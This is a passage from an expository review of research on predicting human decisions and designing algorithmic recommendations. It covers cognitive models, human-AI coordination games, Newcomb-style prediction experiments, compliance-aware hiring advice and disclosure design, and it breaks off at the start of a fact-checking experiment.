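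A model that copies the judges can thus outperform them by being more consistent, but it keeps any mistakes they share. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models the same issue in résumé screening. In this model, an algorithm trained on past human decisions can remove their bias only if those decisions were noisy enough. Inconsistent screeners occasionally let through applicants they would usually reject, and the firm then learns how such people perform. If the screeners apply their bias consistently, the data contain few such cases, and the algorithm repeats the bias or makes it worse.

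### How researchers model human choice

The oldest method is to write down a theory with a few adjustable numbers and fit them to people's choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a standard example, the Rescorla–Wagner model, for a task in which a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The person is assumed to keep an estimated value V for each machine, and to update it after receiving a reward r:

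V ← V + α(r − V)

The number α says how fast the person learns. A second number, β, says how reliably they choose the machine with the higher value. The probability of choosing machine 1 is

exp(βV₁) / [exp(βV₁) + exp(βV₂)].

If both values start at 0.5, α is 0.5 and machine 1 pays out 1, its value rises to 0.75. With β at 2.5, the person then chooses it again with about 65% probability.

A theory like this needs little data about any one person, which makes it attractive for giving advice. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. The user sees an object, has to remember it, and then walks to the matching end of a maze. An assistant watches the user's moves and, in simulations, needed fewer than 100 steps to estimate how quickly their memory decays. It can then decide whether a reminder is enough or it should recommend an action.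 But the simulated users forgot in just the way the assistant assumed, and real people may take a wrong turn for many other reasons.

With more data, researchers can use a neural network to find the pattern. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Peterson and colleagues trained a network on people's choices between risky options in about 13,000 problems. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also rediscovered a central part of prospect theory, the S-shaped curve that relates gains and losses to how much people value them.

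Chess offers far more data, because websites store millions of games along with the players' ratings. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of neural networks, each trained on the games of players at one skill level. Each network predicts the move a player at that level would make, whereas an ordinary chess program looks for the best move. Maia predicts the player's move correctly about half the time, more often than ordinary programs do, and each network is most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. Maia models the typical mistakes of club players, which has no obvious application outside chess.

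A language model can cover many tasks at once because experiments can be described in words. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In all but one comparison, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than theories designed for the particular experiment did.

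Binz and colleagues measure fit by the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each person's actual choice. The table converts their figures back into probabilities, averaged geometrically. Because the tasks offer different numbers of options, the figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Theory made for the task |
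|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

### How well do the models carry over to new tasks?

The lower rows suggest that Centaur learned something general. Oh and Gobet tested this more severely by training fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. On familiar experiments, size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. All fourteen also beat the best model not trained on human choices, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside the training data. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models are trustworthy for the kinds of experiment they were trained on, but unproven on others.

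The same study found that these models use the task and don't merely continue the pattern in a person's earlier choices, at least when the task resembles one they were trained on. When Oh and Gobet hid the content of what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost about 76% of what they had learned from training. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, a 2026 study, is consistent with this finding. It used Centaur's simulations to find theories that also held for people, in a task close to Centaur's training data, and it recommends turning to human participants as tasks become less similar to that data.

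Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out 80% of the time for 50 rounds, and then the odds switch in favour of machine 2. A model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right in most rounds, because people mostly repeat themselves, and whenever the person switches machines, the model's next prediction switches too. If the model has to play alone, it has no human choices to correct it, and it may stay with machine 1 to the end.

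Namazova and colleagues found this weakness in Centaur. It predicted the next choice better than Llama in this task, but adapted less well to the switch when it played alone, and in some runs it never changed machines. In another task, people explored more when they had more choices left, and Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as well as people in that task, so a model can match people's average performance without choosing the way they do. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur also did worse than a model made for the test, both at predicting people and at playing alone.

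Software that watches a manager's decisions as they happen can use them to correct its later predictions. A designer who wants to test a new way of giving advice on simulated managers has no human decisions to correct the simulation with, and so depends on the weaker ability, predicting without such corrections.

Good predictions also don't show that a model decides as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of a well-known learning task, without training them on people's choices in it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur had. Advice changes the conditions of a decision, and a model that matches people for the wrong reasons may then stop matching them. A designer who only wants forecasts may not care how the model produces them.

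### Training a machine with a model of its partner

A designer can also use a model of human behaviour as a practice partner for the machine. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, carry ingredients to a pot, and score points for each soup they serve. They get in each other's way if they don't divide the work well.

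Some of the AI cooks had trained with copies of themselves. These did very well with another copy, but unlike a person, a copy makes no human mistakes and shares all the habits the pair developed in training. Other AI cooks had trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. When Carroll and colleagues paired the AI cooks with real people, those trained with the human model worked better than those trained with copies, which were good at the game but failed to coordinate with people.

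The fixed human model in this experiment captured how people usually play, but not how they reinterpret a partner's behaviour as they watch it. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) modelled this reinterpretation too in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. In their game, a person and an AI on a grid can each walk to a star or a triangle. They can't talk, and they earn points only if both reach the same shape.

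Yu and colleagues first recorded 190 people playing with a known goal and trained a network to imitate them. The network predicted 79% of moves in games by new players, while assuming that people take the shortest path predicted only 45%. The researchers then assumed that a person watching the AI infers its goal from its moves. The person starts with a belief about the goal, then multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely the observed moves would be if the AI had that goal. For example, suppose a step upwards has a probability of 60% for a player going to the star and 30% for one going to the triangle. A person who thought the two goals equally likely would, after seeing that step, think the star twice as likely as the triangle.

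In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI partners:

- an AI trained with copies of itself
- an AI trained with the model of human behaviour
- an AI trained with a model that also inferred the AI's goal from its moves
- two AIs trained with varied groups of artificial partners, without any human data

The AI whose training included people's beliefs had the best results with real people, and its advantage over the AI trained only on human behaviour was highly significant. The behaviour-only AI clearly beat an AI trained with copies of itself, but did not differ significantly from one of the AIs trained with varied artificial partners. The experiment is therefore good evidence for modelling how people interpret a machine, but weaker evidence that imitating their behaviour justifies collecting the data.

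One layout of the grid shows where the gain came from. The AI that took beliefs into account moved up early, making it clear that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people joined it there. The AI trained with copies moved down without revealing its goal, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as it did. These AIs were acting rather than advising, but the early move worked much like a recommendation.

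An AI also performs worse when its model of its partner is wrong. In simulations with a partner who tried to infer the AI's goal, the AI that took beliefs into account scored 0.77, against 0.66 for the AI trained on behaviour alone. With a partner who ignored the AI's actions, it scored lower than the behaviour-only AI, 0.58 against 0.63. A designer has to know which kind of person will use the system, and some workplaces will have both.

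### From unaided decisions to responses

Suppose two managers make identical decisions without advice, but one follows every recommendation and the other ignores them all. A model fitted to their unaided decisions cannot distinguish them, however accurate it is, although advice is useful only to the first. The model does not measure compliance, so a designer has to estimate it from cases in which managers received recommendations, preferably ones that varied at random.

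The data from Yu and colleagues show the problem on a small scale. Their network had learned from accurate data, but the people in it were told which shape to walk to, so they had no reason to respond to the AI. When people had to choose a shape by watching the AI, the network predicted only 61% of their moves. Adding the model of how people infer the AI's goal raised this to 73%.

Predicting what people would decide without advice helps designers see where advice could matter. In McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment, the designers improved the algorithm because they correctly expected people to hire engineers whatever it recommended. A forecast of where people go wrong can also help determine which cases a machine should leave to them. In both uses, the designer has to compare the predicted decision with a better one, because recommending exactly what a manager would have decided anyway would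 leave the manager's errors in place.

Some newer models are built to predict people's responses more directly. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a language model whose training and test data include 78 social science experiments and 1.4 million decisions. Its errors in estimating how strongly an experimental treatment affects people were 82–94% smaller than those of the models it was compared with. Advice is also a treatment, so such a model could in principle forecast the effect of a recommendation before anyone receives it.

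Such simulations have a mixed record and should be checked on real people before they are used. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a review by a large group of social scientists, describes language models whose predictions correlated strongly with the effects of real experiments but systematically overstated their size. Simulated groups also tend to vary less than real ones. This is a serious fault for an adviser, because a simulation of the typical manager does little to predict how a stubborn manager, or one who follows every recommendation, will respond. In another example from the review, a language model told that a product's price was high also inferred that competitors' prices were high, so the researchers had unintentionally varied both. A simulated manager who reads "hire" could similarly infer facts about the applicant that a real manager would not.

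### When people know that a machine is predicting them

Just knowing about a prediction can also change a person's decision. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, which reports four studies with 1,305 participants. They used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In their version, box A contains $1 and box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant may take both boxes or only box B. An AI has already predicted the choice. If it predicted that the participant would take only box B, that box contains $3, and otherwise it is empty. The participant knows these rules but not the prediction, and their choice cannot change what is in the box.

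Taking both boxes therefore always pays $1 more. But someone who believes the AI is good at predicting them may reason that people who take only box B tend to find $3, while people who take both tend to find box B empty and leave with $1. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct, so taking one box isn't necessarily a mistake.

In the first study, 41% of participants took only box B when told that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second, larger study, the shares were 42–45% with an AI and 15% with a random device. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no difference. Across both studies, the odds of taking only box B, and so giving up a guaranteed dollar, were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device.

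None of these studies involved real prediction. In the first, the software always "predicted" that the participant would take only box B. A person who did so received $3 but could have had $4. If the software had always predicted the opposite, the same person would have received nothing instead of $1. This is why Naito and Shirado give a wide range for the average loss, from 10.7% to 42.9% of earnings.

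Participants in the second study, who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, guessed that it would be right about 62% of the time. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar guesses, so belief in the AI's accuracy can't fully explain their choices. They must also have differed in whether they treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted.

The third study applied the puzzle to everyday situations. In one scenario, a company had already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate would interview elsewhere. The candidate then had to accept or decline another firm's interview. Across three such scenarios, people gave up the extra opportunity in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction, so the effect is not specific to AI. The choices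 were hypothetical, and in all four studies the participant's reward depended on the prediction, which is not true of most advice. A doctor who reads an alert, for example, gains nothing from having been predictable. But a worker who thinks that software forecasts their decisions and assigns shifts or bonuses accordingly is in a similar position to the participants.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so box B was always empty. The share who took only box B fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the last one, about twice the share in the earlier experiment with a random device. Across both halves of the study, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for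 much of the rise is that people learned box B was empty and took the dollar. Either way, a firm that tracked only how often its predictions came true would wrongly conclude that its software was getting better.

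## How should a recommendation be designed for the person who reads it?

A designer who can predict how a manager will respond to advice still has to choose what to recommend. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a causal question. The November 2026 version of their framework starts from the decisions the manager would make after each possible recommendation.

### From potential decisions to compliance

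D_f(r) is the decision that the manager would make about an applicant after receiving the recommendation r from a machine that follows the rule f. The recommendation can be "hire", "don't hire" or blank, so each applicant has three potential decisions, only one of which happens. Each decision is a yes or a no, which makes eight possible combinations. McLaughlin and Spiess sort these into four response types.

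| Response type | After "don't hire" | After a blank | After "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | reject | reject | reject |
| Ignore | hire | hire | hire |
| Comply | reject | reject | hire |
| Comply | reject | hire | hire |
| Defy | hire | reject | reject |
| Defy | hire | hire | reject |
| Change | hire | reject | hire |
| Change | reject | hire | reject |

A type describes how a manager responds to advice about one applicant, so the same manager may ignore advice about an engineer and comply with advice about a salesperson.

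Under the monotonicity assumption, a recommendation can only move the decision towards the recommended action, which rules out the last four rows. Two values fully describe each remaining row. The active decision A is the one the manager takes after a blank. Compliance C is 1 if the manager would follow whichever recommendation they received and 0 if they would ignore both.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends partly on the machine. Suppose a machine gives recommendations only for bad applicants. Even "hire" would then indicate a bad applicant, and a sensible manager might respond to it by rejecting the applicant. The assumption therefore restricts the rules a designer may use as well as the behaviour of managers.

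The subscript f shows that the response depends on the machine's whole rule. Suppose half of all applicants are good. If the machine recommends everyone, an applicant marked "hire" still has a 50% chance of being good. If it recommends only 20 applicants in 100, and 18 of those are good, the chance is 90%. The meaning of a blank also depends on the rule. If the machine usually comments on strong applicants, no comment is a bad sign. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore distinguish the active decision from the *unassisted* decision, which the manager would make if the firm had no machine.

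### Triage and response

The firm wants the best average outcome from the manager's final decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess split this average into two parts. The *triage effect* is the average outcome if the manager carried out every recommendation and took the unassisted decision after every blank. The *response effect* is whatever the manager's actual behaviour adds to or subtracts from that, by overriding recommendations or by deciding differently after a blank because the machine is in use. With D₀ for the unassisted decision and Y(d) for the outcome of decision d, the two parts are averages over all applicants of:

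- triage effect: Y(R) if there is a recommendation, Y(D₀) if there is none
- response effect: Y(D) − Y(R) if there is a recommendation, Y(D) − Y(D₀) if there is none

A firm can estimate the triage effect from past records if it knows how each applicant would have turned out. To estimate the response effect, it has to know how managers would respond to a rule it may never have used.

The split shows when simpler designs are good enough. If the manager always complies, the automation benchmark is the best recommendation rule when the manager has no private information or when every applicant must receive a recommendation. If the manager always complies but decides some kinds of case better than the machine, and the machine's presence doesn't change what the manager does with those cases, the best rule is *triage*, which leaves them blank. Triage chooses blanks much as the theory of deferral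 does, except that here the manager may also learn something from a blank.

Neither design is reliably best if managers comply selectively. Let τ be the gain from hiring an applicant instead of rejecting them, which is 1 − c for a good applicant and −c for a bad one. The automation benchmark recommends hiring if τ is positive on average among all applicants with the same features X. But compared with leaving the recommendation blank, "hire" changes the outcome only for applicants whom it leads the manager to hire instead of reject. The value of "hire" is the share of such applicants multiplied by their average τ. Similarly, "don't hire" is worth sending if τ is negative on average among the applicants whom it leads the manager to reject instead of hire.

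Economists who study *instrumental variables* know this problem well. If a lottery offers places on a training course, comparing winners with losers shows the course's effect only on people who attend because they won, not on those who would have found a place anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess adapt the tools that Imbens and Angrist developed for such cases in 1994, treating the recommendation like the lottery.

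### The hiring experiment in full

The experiment, in which 1,083 subjects each made 25 decisions, was designed to reveal these differences. The five applicants of each personality type were two engineers, two salespeople and one communications applicant. A control group received no advice, and four other groups received advice from algorithms that followed different rules. The "predictive" rule is the automation benchmark.

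| Type | Good applicants | Good applicants, without engineers | Predictive | Complementary | Triage | Complementary triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | don't hire | don't hire | don't hire | don't hire |
| B, C | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | hire | hire | blank | blank |
| D | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | hire | hire | hire | hire |
| E | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | hire | don't hire | hire | don't hire |

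The complementary rule leaves engineers out of the calculation, which reverses the benchmark's advice on type E. Both type E engineers and the communications applicant are good, and both salespeople are bad. Hiring is therefore right for three of the five applicants, but for only one of the three non-engineers, who are the only applicants whose outcome the advice could change.

The triage rule leaves types B and C blank because a subject can always judge these applicants correctly by role alone. The engineers and salespeople of these types are all good, and the communications applicants are all bad. The complementary triage rule also leaves these types blank, and it gives the reversed advice on type E.

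The next table compares the subjects' results with those of a perfectly rational person who has the same information. The rational person's results follow from the make-up of the 25 applicants.

| Group | Correct decisions | Perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69.5% | 76% |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 84% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 92% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 92% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 96% |

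A firm that carried out the complementary rule directly would get only 72% of decisions right, four points fewer than with the predictive rule. The complementary rule's triage effect is therefore worse, but the subjects' responses added almost ten points because they overrode the advice in the right places. With the predictive rule, their responses added almost nothing.

Complementary triage is the best of the four rules in theory, since a rational person using it would make only one mistake, on the type E communications applicant. In practice it came second to the complementary rule, though the difference is small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that a blank leaves the decision to a person who decides inconsistently. Without advice, subjects hired applicants from each role about as often as applicants in that role were good, so they hired roughly 60% of the salespeople, when hiring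 all of them would have been right more often. A "hire" recommendation for types B and C helps such a person decide more consistently, even though a rational person would do better with the blank.

Complexity seems to have mattered too. Of the 961 subjects who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly. These subjects did as well as the others with the predictive rule, but only those who had understood their algorithm did better with the more refined rules. General attentiveness probably doesn't explain this difference, because more attentive subjects should also have done better with the predictive rule.

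The task was much easier than using an algorithm's advice at work. About 35% of the 1,675 people who began the survey failed a first set of questions and never took part. The rest could see an exact description of the algorithm's rule as well as the chart of applicants. They also had no reason to fear overriding the algorithm, whereas at work a recommendation may change what a manager wants as well as what the manager believes.

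People who don't know the rule may not interpret advice as the framework suggests. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on advice from an opaque algorithm, concludes that people may not treat such advice as a signal of known strength. A manager who receives "hire" from unfamiliar software can't tell whether it means a 90% or a 55% chance. The complementary rule requires more of the manager, who has to realise that "don't hire" was never meant for engineers.

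### Designing with little data

A firm usually has only records of past applicants and of what its managers decided without advice. These records don't show whether managers will follow recommendations, whether the new software will change their decisions when it gives no recommendation, or how their responses will vary from one recommendation rule to another. The records also have the selective labels problem, because they typically include outcomes only for the applicants whom managers accepted.

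Even if the firm could solve the last problem, several patterns of behaviour would fit the same records. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore look for a *maximin* rule, which gives the best result under the least favourable behaviour that the data and assumptions allow, and they call this approach learning from mistakes. For each kind of applicant, the designer looks separately at those whom managers rejected and those whom they hired. If the rejected applicants were worth hiring on average, the machine recommends "hire". If the firm would have done better on average by rejecting the hired applicants, the machine recommends "don't hire". If both are true, it sends the recommendation with the larger total gain, and if neither is, it sends a blank.

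The rule guarantees that decisions will not get worse on average if three assumptions hold. The first is monotonicity. The second is that managers are at least as likely to follow the advice when they would have been wrong without it as when they would have been right. The third is that decisions made against the advice, or when the software gives none, are on average no worse than unassisted ones. The third would fail if managers came to rely on the software and paid less attention whenever it gave no advice.

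The resulting rule is the same as the triage rule, although triage normally assumes perfect compliance. In the worst case that the assumptions allow, whether the manager follows the advice is unrelated to whether the manager or the algorithm is right. A manager who follows advice at random gains less than one who always follows it, but the same advice is best for both.

A designer with more faith in managers can assume that they are at least κ times as likely to comply when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the machine should then recommend reversing a decision whenever the share of mistakes is at least 1/(1 + κ). For type E applicants, 36% of the control group's hires and 53% of its rejections were mistakes. With κ at 1, the threshold is 50%, so the rule recommends hiring them. With these figures, the advice switches to "don't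 hire", as in the complementary rule, only when κ reaches about 4. Designers can't tell from the control group's data whether 4 is realistic, so they could have arrived at the best rule in the experiment by this method only by guessing κ.

A firm could replace the guess with an experiment, trying several rules at random and then choosing, for each kind of applicant, the recommendation that led to the best decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this method finds the best combination of the recommendations tried, if each recommendation has the same effect whichever rule it comes from.

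Their own experiment casts doubt on that condition. If it held, the triage rule, which the method selected, should have done at least as well as every other rule tested. It scored 78.8%, against 81.6% for the complementary rule, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The same recommendation meant different things in different groups. Subjects in the control group learned nothing from a blank, but in the triage group a blank meant type B or C, which settled the decision for anyone who understood the rule. The frequency of recommendations may also matter. If people respond more when a larger share of their cases come with a recommendation, as in the model of *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a pilot in a few cases would understate the effect of using the software in all of them.

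### When people follow only some of the advice

Other researchers describe the human more simply, by how often they follow advice. This is useful because adherence can be very low. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask how a designer should adjust recommendations for people who follow them only some of the time (*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, 2022).

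Their *adherence level* θ is the probability that the person follows the machine. Otherwise the person does what they have always done, which is the baseline policy. The policy that results is a mixture:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

If a person follows a constant share θ of recommendations, the size of θ doesn't affect the best advice for a single decision. The machine affects only the cases where the person follows its advice, and in those it should recommend the best action. But θ does affect the best advice when one decision leads to another, as in a course of treatment, because the person may follow the first recommendation and not the second.

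In an example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, a doctor's usual treatment leads to a good lasting result. A new treatment is slightly better if the doctor follows it up correctly, but the doctor's habitual follow-up to it is harmful. With their numbers, and future results counting for half as much at each step, the usual treatment is worth 0.5 and the new one, fully followed, 0.55. If the doctor follows each recommendation half the time, the result is worth only 0.275, because half the patients start the new treatment and half of those then get the harmful follow-up. Recommending the new treatment is better only if the doctor follows at least 95% of the advice. Otherwise the machine should recommend what the doctor already does.

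The researchers change the numbers to show that the loss from ignoring partial adherence can be arbitrarily large, and that it can also become a gain. If the doctor's usual follow-up is better than the recommended one, following half the advice is worth 0.775, more than the doctor or the machine could achieve alone. This can happen only if neither policy was the best available.

In this model, a standard method for planning sequences of decisions can compute the best recommendations. The same recommendations are best even if the person follows at least a share θ of the advice but picks the worst moments to depart from it. The designer therefore doesn't need to know why people depart from the advice, but does need a good description of what they do instead.

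The model's weakness is that it treats adherence as fixed, when people may adopt one part of a recommendation and not another. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose pension portfolios after receiving AI advice. For several portfolio features, about 28–40% of the difference between recommendations carried over into people's final choices. Differences in the recommended portfolios' return relative to risk did not detectably carry over. An adviser that improved only this quality might therefore have no measurable effect.

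A more general response model gives the probability of every possible action after every possible recommendation, in each situation. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses such a model for systems that advise drivers on acceleration or households on heating. For example, if a driver always accelerates a little more than advised, the system should advise less than the intended acceleration. This model is more flexible, but the designer has to estimate many more probabilities. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* considers a person who combines an adviser's recommendation with the answer of their own AI assistant. Because the adviser can work out what the assistant is likely to answer, it could partly predict how the person will depart from the advice.

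Evidence from at least one workplace suggests that adjusting recommendations can help. Alibaba's software told warehouse workers which size of box to use for each order, but did not account for items that fold or compress. Sun and colleagues predicted which recommendations workers were more likely than not to override, and changed those. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The fall in packing time matters more, because a machine can always reduce overrides by recommending whatever people would have done anyway.

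### Training a model for the team

In all these methods, the designer first obtains a model of cases and people, then uses it to choose what to recommend. Bansal and colleagues instead account for the person's response when training the predictive model. They train it to maximize the expected score of the human and the machine together, so training concentrates on the cases where the machine is confident enough for the person to rely on it.

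The researchers tested two kinds of model on six datasets, two artificial and four real. The expected payoff, calculated from the model's own probabilities, rose in 10 of the 12 combinations. But when they scored each decision as right or wrong, the payoff fell in 9, including all 8 that used real data. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data showed the same mismatch, so it was not caused just by a failure to find the best model.

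On one credit dataset, the new linear model gave uncertain predictions for every application. The simulated person in this test never made mistakes, but 0.5 was deducted for the effort of deciding each case, so the person scored 0.5 alone. With the most accurate model, the pair scored 0.487. A linear model could do no better than give advice that the person would always set aside. When the simulated person was right only 80% of the time, there was more to gain, and training the model for the team raised the expected payoff by 0.133. The test involved no real people, and the simulated ones treated the model's stated confidence as accurate, which would be dangerous if the model were overconfident.

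Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, drop the assumption that people accept advice sensibly. They estimate the probability p that a person will accept advice that contradicts their own judgment in a given case. This probability depends largely on how confident the person is, which is often a poor guide to whether the person is right. Their system, TeamRules, searches for a short list of if–then rules that minimises the total over all cases of

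p × (1 if the team's decision is wrong) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts the person).

The number α measures the time and effort that a contradiction takes, relative to the harm of a wrong decision. The first term makes the system concentrate on cases where people will listen, and the second makes it contradict them only when that is worth the time and effort. In use, the system also gives no advice if p is below one half. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) similarly points out that advice is less worthwhile when people are likely to reject it, because they spend effort considering it either way.

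Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on simulated people, with α set to zero and their acceptance of advice known exactly. In a task based on credit applications, people who usually but not always accepted advice in the right cases made errors in 22.9% of cases when working alone. TeamRules reduced this to 21.1%, while rules trained only for accuracy raised it to 24.1%. For people who accepted advice only where they were already right, the accuracy-trained rules raised the error rate from 22.0% to 41.2%, while TeamRules gave no advice and so left it unchanged. But for people who accepted advice in exactly the right cases, the accuracy-trained rules led to a slightly lower error rate than TeamRules, 10.0% against 11.1%.

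Modelling acceptance therefore helped here mainly by protecting against harm. The simulated people also kept the same habits whatever the machine recommended, so the tests don't measure how the rule affects the way people read advice, or whether withholding advice affects their later trust.

### Training with people in the loop

A designer can allow for such changes by measuring people's responses again each time the advice changes. In *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) did this with advice that contains no recommended action. Their machine learns how to present a case so that people decide it well. It shows people some cases, records their decisions, and trains a small neural network to imitate them. It then adjusts the presentation until the network decides better, shows people the new version, and repeats the process. The network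 only has to be accurate for presentations close to the current one, because the researchers retrain it in every round.

In the first test, 12 computer science students looked at flat pictures of three-dimensional clouds of points. Each cloud formed an X or an O when seen from the right angle. The machine chose the angle, but the students never saw the machine's answer or learned whether theirs was correct. Their accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. The machine could classify the clouds perfectly from angles that were no help to a person, so training it for its own accuracy would not have taught it to choose views useful to the students.

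A second test used real loans and about 6,000 decisions by online workers. The advice was a computer-generated face, introduced as an algorithmic assistant, whose expression varied with the application. At first the expressions were arbitrary, and people did worse with the face than with no advice. After six rounds they made 69% of decisions correctly, compared with 57.5% without advice and 73% for the machine alone. People did about as well when shown a plain predicted probability, so a number is the simpler choice for decisions like these. But the face affected how people worked. Among those who saw it, 83% said they had relied on the loan data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the number.

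The third test concerned private information and used simulated doctors. A patient's risk depended on diabetes, heart disease and how long the patient had waited before coming to hospital. Only the doctor knew the wait, but the machine also had data on race and income, which were partial stand-ins for it. A model trained for its own accuracy used race and income and was right 89% of the time. Some doctors added what they knew about the wait only if the model gave little weight to race and income. They hardly ever did so with this model, and they were also right 89% of the time. Others always added it, so they counted the wait twice, much as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did with evidence they shared with the AI. These doctors were right only 67% of the time.

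When the machine was trained with the doctors' responses, it dropped race and income for the first group, and accuracy reached 100% for both groups. Dropping them improved its advice, even though they made its own predictions more accurate. The machine could learn this without observing the waiting times, because the outcomes in the training data revealed what the doctors must have known. Real outcomes also depend on chance and on things that neither the doctor nor the machine knows, so they would reveal much less about a real doctor's private information.

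## How much of what it knows should the machine disclose?

Besides recommending an action, a machine could show a manager its estimated probability that an applicant is good, say 62%, round this to "likely", or pick out a few facts from the file. *Information design* is the part of economics that studies such choices. In its standard models, the designer commits to a disclosure policy, which the decision maker knows. The machine then examines a case and sends the prescribed message. The decision maker revises their beliefs about the case and acts on them, so the designer can influence the action only through those beliefs.

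In the work below, the designer and the reader both want the correct decision, whereas much of this theory concerns designers who want something different from the reader. If the reader also draws correct conclusions from every message, the machine should disclose everything, because a rational reader can ignore what isn't useful. Any argument for disclosing less must therefore assume that the reader is limited in some way.

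### When should people see the machine's estimate?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) uses a single curve, V(x), to describe how accurately a person decides after seeing a machine's estimate. The machine estimates the probability x that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen x answers correctly. The estimates are calibrated, so the answer is yes in 70% of the cases to which the machine assigns 70%. A machine deciding alone would pick the likelier answer and be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}.

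Suppose the curve V(x) shows that people are right 64% of the time when they see an estimate of 50%, and 84% of the time when they see 90%. When the estimate is 90%, the machine alone would be right 90% of the time, so it should decide. When the estimate is 50%, the machine can only guess, while the person's private information raises accuracy to 64%, so the person should decide. In general, the machine should decide wherever V(x) is below max{x, 1 − x}. A rational person's accuracy would never be below max{x, 1 − x}, because they could always choose the likelier answer. If V(x) is lower, people are misusing the estimate.

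The curve V also shows whether the machine should blur its estimates. Suppose the estimate is 50% in half the cases and 90% in the other half. If the machine sends the same message in every case, that message amounts to an estimate of 70%, and people get 71% of the cases right. If people see the exact estimates, they get 64% right in the first half and 84% in the second, which averages 74%. Exact estimates do better here because the curve at 70% lies below the straight line between its points at 50% and 90%. A curve that never rises above the straight line between any two of its points is *convex*. If V is convex, people should see the exact estimate in every case they decide. If the machine decides the 90% cases and people decide the 50% cases, accuracy rises to 77%.

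V need not be convex. If people stop checking once the machine seems fairly sure, a vaguer message may make them more accurate. But any disclosure policy amounts to replacing some of the machine's estimates with averages of them, so a designer who knows V can calculate the result of every policy without testing each one.

This shortcut assumes that V stays the same under every disclosure policy. A message of "70%" must lead to the same accuracy whether every case behind it has an estimate of 70% or half have 50% and half have 90%. The assumption usually fails when the person and the machine rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, the person's own information always matches the machine's estimate. If every case behind the message "50%" has an estimate of 50%, the person has no idea either and is right half the time. If the message instead covers an equal mixture of cases at 0% and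 100%, the person can tell which is which and is always right.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o, which had no web access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and the chance of a further prize.

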